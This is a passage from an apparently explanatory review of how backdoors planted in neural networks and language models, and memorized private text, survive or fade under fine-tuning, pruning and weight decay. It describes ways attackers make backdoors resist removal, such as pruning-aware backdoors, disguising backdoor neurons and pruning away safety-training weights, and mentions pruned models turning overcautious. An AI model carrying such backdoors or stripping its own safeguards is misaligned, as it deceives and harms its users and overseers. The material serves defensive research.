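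More fine-tuning helped little unless the data were new. The 5,000 records make up 625 batches, so the model had already gone through them nearly five times. Another 3,100 steps on the same records lowered the 7B model's attack success rate only from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 left it at 16%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the new records came from failed attempts at fixing software and the run was longer. But the result matches the finding that a model stopped forgetting planted benchmark questions when it trained repeatedly on the same text.

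The backdoor survived benign fine-tuning better in an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped. It still worked on 40% of triggered inputs in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model. This resembles the film-review result, where a backdoor survived almost completely if the attacker had trained on the developer's own data. But here the planting and fine-tuning data shared only two complete records, so other differences between the two versions may have mattered too.

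The 30B model solved 101 of 300 test tasks before the backdoor was planted and only 20 afterwards, so a developer would probably have rejected it. A more careful attacker might have planted a backdoor that did less damage, and it is hard to know whether that backdoor would have faded as quickly.

### Starting strength and the direction of clean gradients

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with two quantities, which come from asking what a single clean training step does to the backdoor. As before, the backdoor loss is low when the backdoor works. A small change in the weights changes this loss by the backdoor gradient multiplied by the change, weight by weight, and added up. In plain gradient descent, the change is −learning rate × clean gradient. Therefore

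backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − learning rate × sum of (backdoor gradient × clean gradient)

Suppose a model has only two weights, with backdoor gradients of 3 and 1. If the clean gradients are −2 and 1, multiplying the two gradients for each weight and adding the results gives −6 + 1 = −5. At a learning rate of 0.01, the clean step raises the backdoor loss by 0.05, which weakens the backdoor. If the clean gradients are 2 and 1, the sum is 7, and the clean step strengthens the backdoor even though the trigger never appears in the data.

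The formula has two parts, the loss at the start and the agreement between the gradients. The researchers measure them as

strength = −ln(backdoor loss)

compatibility = sum of (backdoor gradient × clean gradient) ÷ length of the backdoor gradient

They add a tiny constant to the loss in the first formula, in both theory and practice, only to keep the logarithm finite.

A further step, which is not in the paper, shows how the two fit together. When a model is almost certain to produce an output, both the loss and its gradient are roughly proportional to the small remaining probability of producing something else. The length of the backdoor gradient is then some constant a times the backdoor loss. Putting this into the formula above gives

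strength after ≈ strength before + learning rate × a × compatibility

If compatibility is negative, each clean step subtracts about the same amount of strength. For example, a backdoor that starts with a strength of 10 and loses 0.005 per step reaches zero strength after 2,000 steps, when the model gives the malicious output a probability of about 37%. At the same rate, a backdoor that starts at 15 lasts 3,000 steps. If clean training is only half as incompatible, the first backdoor lasts 4,000 steps.

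The attack success rate can stay high even after a backdoor has lost most of its strength. In the same example, the first backdoor's strength has fallen from 10 to 3 after 1,400 steps, but the model still gives the malicious output a probability of about 95%, so a tester would see almost no change. These figures are only illustrative, because the approximation becomes poor once the output is no longer nearly certain, and compatibility may not stay constant.

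The measurements broadly support the account. Compatibility was negative in all three models, which fits how much their backdoors faded. The 7B model had the strongest backdoor (10.9, against 9.5 for the 3B model and 10.0 for the 30B) and the least negative compatibility (−0.079, against −0.121 and −0.135), and its backdoor survived best. Three models are too few to show much, so the researchers also made many variants of the 7B model that differed mainly in either strength or compatibility. When compatibility was close to zero, the weakest backdoors still worked on 23% of triggered inputs after benign fine-tuning, and the strongest on up to 95%. When strength was roughly constant, survival rose with compatibility, although not at every point.

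A supplier can also raise survival deliberately, and Zhan and colleagues raised it from 20% to 74% in the 7B model.

The account has acknowledged limits. It describes one small step from the starting weights, but gradients change direction over thousands of steps. The variants separated the two quantities only approximately. The account also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and it assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so its step could weaken a backdoor that the raw gradients would strengthen.

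### What this explains about the sleeper agents

Differences in starting strength could explain some of the disagreement between sleeper-agent experiments. All five replicated models began with an attack success rate of 100%, but a backdoor can have that rate at a strength of either 5 or 15. Further planting can keep strengthening a backdoor after its success rate stops changing, which fits the greater durability of the 70B models that trained for longer. The returns should diminish, though, because the gradients that strengthen a backdoor shrink along with its loss. This may be why longer planting stopped helping in the 15-backdoor study.

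Compatibility could explain why the choice of removal data matters so much. Training on pirate answers requires a large change in how the model begins almost any reply, and the gradients probably conflict with repeating an insult. Helpful answers in a familiar style produce smaller gradients that are less likely to conflict with it. Neither study of the Llama models measured strength or compatibility, so this is only a plausible reading of their results.

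Some results still don't fit this account. For a backdoor to disappear and then return, compatibility would have to change from negative to positive during training, and the account doesn't predict when this would happen. It also doesn't explain why distilled reasoning made backdoors more fragile.

Installation methods may also differ in more than how firmly the model learns the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues built 54 model organisms from two small language models using seven training methods, then tested how well tools for examining a network's internal activity could find the planted behaviour. The tools' success depended strongly on the training method, and large differences remained among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. They did not test removal. But if the training method changes how visible a behaviour is inside the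 network, it could also change how vulnerable that behaviour is to later training, in ways that neither the attack success rate nor the backdoor loss would reveal.

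## Can pruning cut a backdoor out?

Pruning sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. It can disrupt a backdoor without relying on gradients to do so, but the developer has to know which weights or neurons to prune. In image classifiers, the best methods remove most backdoors with little loss of accuracy, even when the developer doesn't know the trigger. They work less well against attackers who plan for them. In language models, the results depend heavily on what the backdoor does.

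### Removing silent neurons

A network usually has more neurons than its task needs, and a backdoor can occupy the spare ones. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, looked at the last convolutional layer (a layer that detects visual patterns) of a backdoored face classifier. Some neurons there were almost silent on ordinary photographs but active when the trigger appeared. Removing a neuron that does nothing on clean inputs should cost no accuracy, which suggests the following procedure:

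1. Run clean inputs through the network and record each neuron's average activity in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active neuron, then the next least active, and so on, checking accuracy on clean inputs each time.
3. Stop when accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, which was 4% in these experiments.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

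Pruning first removes neurons that respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so accuracy and the backdoor don't change. It then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the attack success rate falls sharply. After that, it starts to remove neurons that clean inputs need. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has failed, so has to keep pruning until accuracy drops. In these experiments, the backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

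Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three tasks. In face recognition, the network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. In speech recognition, a noise pattern made the network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. In traffic sign recognition, a sticky note on a sign made the network misclassify it as another type of sign. Pruning without fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

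Fine-tuning without pruning often fails, partly because weight decay is slow. If a neuron outputs zero for every clean input, its weights get no gradient from clean data, and weight decay alone won't shrink them noticeably. But fine-tuning without pruning completely removed the face backdoor. This may be because a neuron with low average activity can still respond to some clean images, and because fine-tuning can also change the layers after it.

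### An attacker who expects pruning

An attacker who knows about this defence can prune the network before the developer does. In Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack, the attacker trains a clean network, removes its silent neurons and trains the rest on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to share neurons with the ordinary task. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stay silent. When the developer prunes the network, they remove these neurons before the ones that carry the backdoor.

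The attack worked well against pruning alone. In the face classifier, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. In the speech classifier, weakening the backdoor as much as before lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The traffic sign backdoor kept a high success rate even as accuracy fell.

Fine-tuning partly solves this problem. Clean inputs now activate the neurons that hold the backdoor, so training on clean data can change them. The table gives accuracy on clean inputs, then the attack success rate.

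| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
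| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

The traffic sign results fit the explanation, since fine-tuning alone worked much better against the pruning-aware backdoor than against the ordinary one, but the speech results don't fit, since fine-tuning worked slightly worse against the pruning-aware backdoor. Fine-pruning was at least as good as fine-tuning in every row, so a developer who can't tell which attack they face should prefer it.

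Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might defeat fine-pruning too by supplying weights close to a minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor still works. The backdoors that Wei and colleagues trained into flat regions of the loss come close to this.

Fine-pruning has also done badly against newer attacks. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, Lin, Liu and colleagues tested it on eight backdoors in a classifier of small photographs, using 5% of the training data for the defence. After fine-pruning, the attacks still succeeded 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 34.8% after plain fine-tuning. Blended, which uses a faint overlaid image, still succeeded 99.3% of the time after fine-pruning. One likely reason is that many neurons serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task, even when the attacker did not arrange it, so low activity on clean inputs is a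 poor guide to which neurons carry the backdoor.

### Choosing neurons by sensitivity

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), a method by Wu and Wang, finds neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. It first changes the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on clean images. In a backdoored network, this can strengthen the backdoor neurons enough to set off the backdoor without the trigger. ANP then multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the masks to bring the loss back down. Finally, it removes the neurons with the lowest masks.

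Two comparisons gave different results for ANP. Lin and colleagues found that it left an average attack success rate of 36.5%. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found 14.3% over a partly different set of attacks, even though they allowed the defence only 1% of the clean data. For the Blended attack, Lin and colleagues found 84.9%, and Li, Jiang and Yi found 0.9%.

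The difference most likely comes from how the researchers chose the settings. Lin and colleagues used the recommended ones, whereas Li, Jiang and Yi tuned each defence to perform best against the different attacks. A developer without the trigger can't do this, so they would probably get a result closer to the higher figure. Even with tuning, one attack worked on 77.4% of triggered images.

### Choosing neurons by what unlearning changes

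Lin and colleagues instead make the network unlearn its ordinary task. They run training in reverse on clean images until accuracy falls to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, and record how far each neuron's weights have moved. Surprisingly, the neurons whose weights move most also tend to be the ones that would change most if the developer could make the network unlearn the poisoned images.

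Their explanation is that backdoor neurons can become much more active than others, so changing them is an easy way to change the network's behaviour a lot. Unlearning clean images makes these neurons more active, so that they overwhelm the ones that classify correctly, while unlearning poisoned images makes them less active. Both change the backdoor neurons' weights a lot.

The researchers then return to the original backdoored network and select the 15% of neurons that moved most. In those neurons, they zero the 70% of weights that moved most. Eliminating one backdoor completely by removing whole neurons would have reduced accuracy to 69.5%, compared with 80.9% for removing individual weights.

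A second stage fine-tunes the network to recover accuracy. In tests on four backdoors, ordinary fine-tuning brought accuracy back above 90% but raised the attack success rate from zero to between 1.7% and 7.6%. Some of this increase may be ordinary misclassification. But the network can't learn the trigger from clean images, so the higher figures suggest that part of the backdoor survived the pruning.

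To limit this, Lin and colleagues penalize large gradients during fine-tuning, because neurons in backdoored networks tend to have larger gradients than those in clean ones. Each step mixes 30% of the ordinary gradient with 70% of the gradient measured a short distance uphill, as in sharpness-aware minimization. This kept the attack success rate below 3% in the same tests.

Across all eight attacks, the full method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 2.2% and slightly raised accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced attack success to 1.0%, but accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8%. It was less effective when only 1% of the training images were poisoned instead of 5% or 10%, possibly because the backdoor neurons then moved less distinctly. This is a serious weakness because a real attacker would prefer to poison as few images as possible.

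### Weight size and weight decay

The simplest way to choose which weights to prune is by size. Engineers who want a smaller, faster network often remove the smallest weights, assuming these matter least. Weight decay also reduces the size of weights, but it shrinks them all by the same proportion and removes none outright.

If backdoor neurons tend to have large norms, as Zhu and colleagues found when they developed FT-SAM, pruning the smallest weights removes the backdoor last. In the earlier example, the backdoor neuron had a norm of 4 and the ordinary neuron had a norm of 1. Decay leaves that ratio unchanged, so pruning by size would still remove the ordinary neuron first.

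Pruning the largest neurons instead would destroy much of the network's ordinary ability. Li, Jiang and Yi therefore look for neurons that are larger than their contribution to clean accuracy would explain. They give each neuron a mask between 0 and 1, as ANP does, and minimize

clean loss + λ × sum over all neurons of (mask × norm)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping a neuron costs more the larger it is, so a large neuron that does little for clean images soon loses its mask. If neither neuron in the example above affected the clean loss, the mask of the one with norm 4 would fall four times as fast as the mask of the one with norm 1. Unlike the pull of weight decay, this one stays constant as the mask shrinks, so the mask can reach zero.

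This penalty is enough for simple backdoors, but some advanced attacks produce backdoor neurons with small norms. The full method therefore first trains the network to do badly on clean images while penalizing large weights. This shrinks the clean neurons faster than the backdoor neurons, which makes the backdoor easier to identify. A separate step finds the neurons that clean accuracy depends on most and protects them from pruning.

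With 500 clean images, the method reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from about 99% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by less than one point. It was least effective against DFST, an attack that manipulates the network's internal features and still worked on 20.4% of triggered images. It was also less effective at low poisoning rates. At the lowest rate tested, a simple patch backdoor still worked 10.4% of the time, and accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 85.8%.

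The method assumes that whoever trained the network used weight decay or something similar. Decay shrinks neurons that contribute little, so a neuron's size normally indicates its importance, and a large neuron with no apparent purpose is suspicious. Li, Jiang and Yi found the relationship between size and importance less clear in lightly regularized networks and in networks that had not finished training. Weight decay can therefore help against backdoors by making them easier to find, even if it doesn't erase them.

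A developer who trains on poisoned data controls the weight decay setting, but one who downloads a finished network does not. The supplier could train without decay. In principle, they could also disguise the backdoor neurons afterwards. Where batch normalization follows a layer, dividing a neuron's incoming weights by ten makes the neuron look unimportant but leaves the network's output essentially unchanged.

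### Language models

General-purpose pruning weakens some backdoors in language models, but it also makes the models considerably worse at predicting text. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, tested pruning on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. Pruning reduced the average success rate of backdoors that make the model refuse requests from 84.1% to 27.2%. For backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests, the rate fell only from 96.1% to 85.7%. In both cases perplexity rose by more than half, from below 8 to between 11 and 12. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the refusal backdoors to 38.0% without raising perplexity.

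Pruning may have weakened the backdoor more than the harmful-compliance result shows. The model already complied with an elevated share of harmful requests without the trigger, and removing the backdoor would not change that.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying idea more directly in *ToxScreen*. They expected a backdoor to sit in a small part of the network, and general abilities to be spread widely because the model learned them from varied data. If so, pruning should damage the backdoor first. They applied five kinds of pruning to backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

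Pruning weakened backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, but only somewhat more than it weakened the model's general ability. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers (which process each token separately) reduced it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score, but this overstates how much ability they kept, because random guessing scores 25%. Counting only the part of the score above chance, they kept a little under 60%, while the backdoor kept 48% of its success rate after the attention heads were removed and 33% after the MLP layers were removed.

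Backdoors that make the model's answers negative in tone did not fit the idea. The same pruning reduced their success rate from 46% to about 26%, roughly in line with the model's loss of above-chance ability. Removing 90% of the model lowered MMLU scores to chance but raised the backdoors' success rate to between 61% and 81%. Another model judged whether each answer was strongly negative, so part of this rise may come from how that judge rated the output of a badly damaged model.

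The best way to choose what to cut may also depend on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing attention heads to remove. A gradient-based method worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but two others worked better when it was a writing style. A developer who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which method to use.

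### Finding a trigger first

Pruning can be far more precise if the developer has an input that triggers the bad behaviour. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for a short string of tokens that makes a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. They then compare each neuron's activity with and without the string, and shrink the weights of neurons whose activity rises sharply or changes sign. Setting these weights to zero damaged the model's other abilities too much, so the method keeps a small fraction of each weight.

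The method changed only about 0.1% of neurons. Across five models and four attacks, it cut the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.9%, while general-purpose pruning cut it to 29.9%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

These results have two weaknesses. The method accepts a string as a trigger only if it works at least 90% as well as the original trigger, and a real developer would not know how well the original works. It is also unclear whether the search finds the backdoor, because the strings were mostly gibberish that did not resemble the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues tried three similar searches on their own models, and all three found general jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger.

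Yet pruning based on these strings also cut the real triggers' success rate to 2.5%. The strings and the triggers may use the same neurons, or the pruning may have weakened the model's ability to comply with harmful requests in general. In the second case, pruning would do nothing against a backdoor like German-switching, which doesn't involve harmful requests.

Some backdoors respond to a topic, a style or several triggers at once, rather than to a single string. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) say fine-pruning and similar methods have limited effect on these backdoors. They instead train a clean model on a small amount of data and merge its weights with those of the backdoored model, which dilutes the backdoor without having to locate it.

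### Harmful behaviour and safety training

A model's ability to comply with harmful requests does seem to depend on remarkably few weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave every weight a score based on examples of harmful answers:

score = weight × gradient of the loss on the harmful answer

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about the negative of its score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Removing it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

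Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, at most about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers even under strong jailbreaks. Removing weights chosen using examples of one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The models kept most of their abilities but became overcautious, refusing some harmless questions about finance.

But the pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, and fine-tuning them on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Other researchers have used pruning to remove memorized text, which also raises the question of whether the information is erased (discussed below).

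Pruning also helped prevent emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues identified the weights that contribute to it, removed them from the original model, and then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. The models still learned the narrow behaviour but were much less misaligned on other topics. Removing the weights behind harmful answers did not have this effect, so harmful answers and emergent misalignment seem to depend on different parts of the network.

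Safety training is also vulnerable to pruning. One jailbreak in these experiments pruned the weights that support refusals and left the ability to produce harmful answers intact. Orgad and colleagues also cite earlier work that traced safety training to less than 3% of a model's weights. These cuts were deliberate, so they don't show how much safety a model loses when a developer prunes it only to save memory. Developers should still repeat their safety tests after compressing a model, because *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that a model can appear harmless until someone prunes it.

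## Does memorized private text fade in the same way?

Private text that a language model sees only once or twice, early in pretraining, seems to fade much as benchmark questions do. Unusual or often repeated text fades more slowly, and fine-tuning can bring back some of the private text that faded. Weight decay does little to stop a network from memorizing a secret that stays in its training data.

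### Weight decay against a planted secret

Carlini and colleagues trained a small model that completed a planted social security number. In most of their later experiments, they planted a nine-digit number. There are a billion such numbers, so the maximum exposure is log₂(10⁹), or about 30. After training on the sentence "The random number is 281265017", the model ranked that number first, with a score of 14.63. The runner-up, 281265117, differed by one digit and scored 18.56. Each extra point halves the probability, so the model gave the true number about 15 times the probability of the runner-up.

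Exposure spiked each time the model trained on the batch containing the secret, then fluctuated and sometimes fell before the next spike. After one pass through the data, exposure was 3, which puts the secret in the top eighth of candidates. After three passes it was 8, which puts the secret in the top 0.4%.

The researchers then tried weight decay, as an L2 penalty, to defend against memorization. With the full training text, the model was too small to overfit, and the penalty changed neither its performance nor its memorization. They therefore trained it on only 5% of the text, and it did overfit. The penalty then reduced the overfitting but did not change the secret's exposure.

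This experiment tests whether weight decay prevents memorization, not whether it removes a secret that no longer appears in the training data. The secret stayed in the data, so on every pass new gradients could restore whatever weight decay had shrunk. The researchers also don't report the strength of the penalty, and a much stronger one might have had some effect.

Two other defences also failed. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, made no significant difference at rates that preserved accuracy. The secret still ranked first after quantization, which here rounded each trained weight to one of 256 values.

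All three methods are meant to prevent overfitting or shrink the network, but memorization did not depend on overfitting. In the run on 5% of the text, exposure peaked on the tenth pass, when the model also performed best on new text. Further passes made it overfit without raising exposure.

Batch size mattered much more. In a model with 200 units per layer, exposure was 9.0 with a batch size of 16 and 28.8 with 256, although both versions predicted new text about equally well. Smaller batches also made backdoors fade sooner in federated learning. Among equally accurate models, the choice of optimizer made no significant difference.

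Like planted secrets, some real ones could be extracted from trained models. Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails a US regulator had released. They tested ten credit card and social security numbers that the employees had typed, and could extract three.

### After the secret leaves the data

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained one model with planted examples and another without them. They then trained both on clean data alone and tested how well an attacker could still detect the planted examples.

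Researchers trained a speech recognition model on data containing 20 copies of each secret, then removed the secrets and continued training. Over the next 10,000 steps, average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, making the secrets about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, only slightly above the level for secrets the model had never seen.

They also tested a language model with 110 million weights, trained on a single pass through a large web corpus. They planted strings of random tokens in one batch, with up to 100 copies of each. Exposure reached only about 2 and returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. This is weaker evidence of forgetting because the model had barely memorized the strings.

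In one experiment, researchers planted ten copies each of hard-to-classify photographs in an image classifier's training data. About 20,000 steps later, the classifier's accuracy on them had levelled off, as if it had completely forgotten them. But when a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training data, picked out a photograph as planted, it was still right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bordt and colleagues used accuracy to measure how much their models forgot benchmark questions, so the models may have kept traces that a more sensitive test would detect.

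Models forgot examples more slowly when they were hard to learn or appeared many times. A telephone number is hard to learn because the rest of the training text doesn't help predict it. Results from benchmark questions may therefore overestimate how fast models forget private numbers.

Changing the learning rate for the whole run had little effect on forgetting, probably because it affects both planting and later training. But when the rate dropped to a tenth partway through the run, the classifier took much longer to forget photographs planted just before the drop, because each later step was only a tenth as large. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning should be slow to erase private text from pretraining, because it usually uses low learning rates.

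### Forgotten by whom?

Whether a model has forgotten an example also depends on what the attacker knows. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains a single number, its estimate of the average of the data. Each training step moves the estimate towards one example:

new estimate = (1 − 2 × learning rate) × old estimate + 2 × learning rate × example

Suppose two runs differ in one early example and then see the same data in the same order. At a learning rate of 0.05, the difference between their estimates shrinks by 10% at each step. After 100 steps only about 0.003% remains, but it never reaches zero. An attacker who knows all the other data and their order could repeat the training with and without the example and see which result matches.

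On a simple image classifier, this attack still identified the planted examples with 97% accuracy after 95 further passes through the data.

Real attackers rarely know the order of the training data. If each run draws its later examples at random, two runs that differ in one early example also differ for many other reasons, and these differences hide that example's trace. For the averaging model, the researchers prove a limit on how well anyone can tell the two runs apart, and this limit halves whenever the number of later steps doubles. An example can be forgotten in this sense even if some of its trace remains in the weights.

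An early example can also determine which solution training reaches. The researchers constructed a clustering problem in which a single outlier did this. After training continued on much more data, an attacker could still tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been included.

### A floor under forgetting

Forgetting may also stop before it is complete. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) paused language models' training on Wikipedia articles, trained them once on a batch of new articles, and then resumed the original training. They tracked how often the model's top prediction for the next token in the new articles was correct. This accuracy fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly towards a floor. The floor was higher in larger models and when the researchers repeated the new articles several times before resuming the original training.

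Part of the floor is ordinary language ability, because a language model can correctly predict many words in an article it has never seen, and larger models predict more of them. The floor therefore does not establish that private text survives indefinitely. The benchmark experiments avoid this problem by including a comparison with unseen questions.

The floor may also be due to a lack of fresh text. The models trained on the same 103 million tokens dozens of times, and Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting stalled when they trained repeatedly on a fixed set of about that size.

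Tirumala and colleagues also found that models memorize nouns and numbers sooner than verbs and adjectives. This is bad for privacy because names, addresses and telephone numbers consist mostly of nouns and numbers.

### One pass or many

When a model makes many passes over a dataset, each pass reinforces its memory of a secret. Large language models mostly train in a single pass over a large corpus, so a text that occurs once is not reinforced, and the model may train on billions of tokens of other text afterwards. Results from the small models that Carlini and colleagues trained for many passes therefore overestimate the risk from a rare secret in large language models.

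The researchers' test of Google's Smart Compose, a commercial system that suggests how to finish sentences in emails, supports this. Its model trained on about a billion word sequences, and the researchers planted random phrases in that data, each between 1 and 10,000 times. The phrases planted least often showed no sign of memorization. Even 10,000 copies raised a phrase's exposure only to 10, which was too low for their methods to extract it.

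*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights, trained at a typical pretraining batch size, is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence word for word after a single exposure. Some apparent cases were sequences that appeared in the data more often than a simple search had found. In others, the model could already produce the sequence before training on it, for instance because it was a list of consecutive numbers.

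*Hubble* (2025) tests larger models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into up to 500 billion tokens of pretraining text. The models could forget sensitive text once it stopped appearing in training. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once is safer in a large corpus than in a small one. *Hubble* recommends placing sensitive data early in training, so that later text has the most time to overwrite it.

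### Recited and recollected texts

Some rare texts are still memorized at the end of a full pretraining run. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) investigates why, using the Pythia models. It counts a text as memorized if the model, given the text's first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. It calls a memorized text recited if it occurs more than five times in the training data, and recollected if it occurs five times or fewer.

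Their method resembles the earlier calculation of what one clean step does to a backdoor, but splits the change in loss into three factors:

change in loss ≈ −(length of the text's gradient) × (length of the update) × alignment

Alignment is the cosine similarity between the direction an update moves the weights and the direction that would lower the loss on this text fastest. It is negative if the update makes the model forget the text. Each update is the sum of contributions from the text itself, the other training data and weight decay, so the researchers could calculate a separate alignment for each. The table gives the results for a model with a billion weights.

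| Kind of text | Alignment with its own update | Effect of other training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Steadily works against it |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Almost none |
| Not memorized | About 0.18 | Almost none |

Training on other data constantly overwrites the model's memory of the recited texts, but training on their many copies keeps restoring it. The recollected texts don't need this repetition, because training on other data moves the weights in directions that hardly affect the model's memory of them.

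Weight decay followed the same pattern. It worked against recited texts throughout training, mainly in the lower layers, where the model was also most sensitive to changes. It had almost no effect on recollected texts in the second half of training. In the largest models, it slightly favoured memorized texts on average. Weight decay therefore seems weakest against the rare details that a model has nevertheless memorized, which matter most for privacy.

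This does not mean that most rare texts survive, because the researchers chose texts that the finished model could still reproduce, which excluded any that other data had overwritten. Some of the recollected texts may also have had more copies than an exact search would find. The alignments are estimates because the researchers could not repeat the original pretraining. They instead simulated single steps from saved versions of the models, leaving out AdamW's running average of past gradients.

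To test whether the weights they had identified mattered, they also ranked the weights by how much each had helped the model learn the memorized texts, then set the top ones to zero. In the billion-weight model, zeroing no more than 0.002% of the weights stopped it from reproducing any of the sampled texts, with little effect on its predictions for other text. In models up to this size, disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the reproduction.

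However, the researchers had to know which texts to remove, and they didn't retrain the models afterwards to see whether the texts came back.

### Fine-tuning that brings text back

Two studies from 2026 show that a model can start producing memorized text again after it has mostly stopped. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text that contained none of them. One of the models, GPT-2 Medium, then gave the right address for only 42 of 100 test names.

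The researchers then had the model guess addresses, selected the 50 guesses to which it gave the highest probability, and trained LoRA adapters on them. Although they supplied no correct addresses, the model then got 63 of the 100 test addresses right. Adding the same adapters to a matching model that had never been trained on the test addresses left its score unchanged at 13. The adapters had therefore recovered something from the earlier training rather than taught the model to guess better. Across six models, the gain was between 6 and 21 addresses out of 100.

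Telephone numbers may be harder to recover than these email addresses. Most of the addresses contained the person's name, so even a partial memory could be enough to complete one. Recovery was much weaker when the researchers used random strings instead. It almost disappeared when they used an explicit unlearning method rather than ordinary further training.

Fine-tuned models reproduced copyrighted books much more completely. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data and sampled 100 answers for each passage. They measured the share of each book's words that appeared in exact matches of at least five words.

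Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of each book by this measure, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced an average of 48.5% of each book by other authors. Most of the matches were shorter than ten words, so this figure overstates how much continuous text they reproduced. But in the most extreme case, passages of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

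Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had very little, so learning to expand summaries was not enough to cause the effect. The researchers think that training on text from the pretraining data restores the model's access to other text it memorized during pretraining.

Llama 3.1 405B could be tested at every stage, because its developer released versions from before and after post-training. The pretrained model reproduced up to 92% of a book. Post-training lowered the figure to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Post-training had evidently suppressed most of this text without erasing it.

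A stranger's phone number would probably be harder to recover. The models reproduced more of the popular books, which have more copies and quotations online, whereas a private number may appear only once.

### Limiting influence in advance

Fading depends on what happens after the model has seen a text, whereas differential privacy limits the effect of each training record from the start. Under differential privacy, adding or removing any one record can raise the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a given record was in the data.

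The usual way to limit memorization is differentially private training, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. Carlini and colleagues found that it worked where weight decay had failed. With the privacy parameter ε at 0.65, exposure was 1.1, close to chance, compared with 31.0 in ordinary training (their estimates can slightly exceed the true maximum). But the loss on new text rose from 1.17 to 1.69, and training took 10 to 100 times as long.

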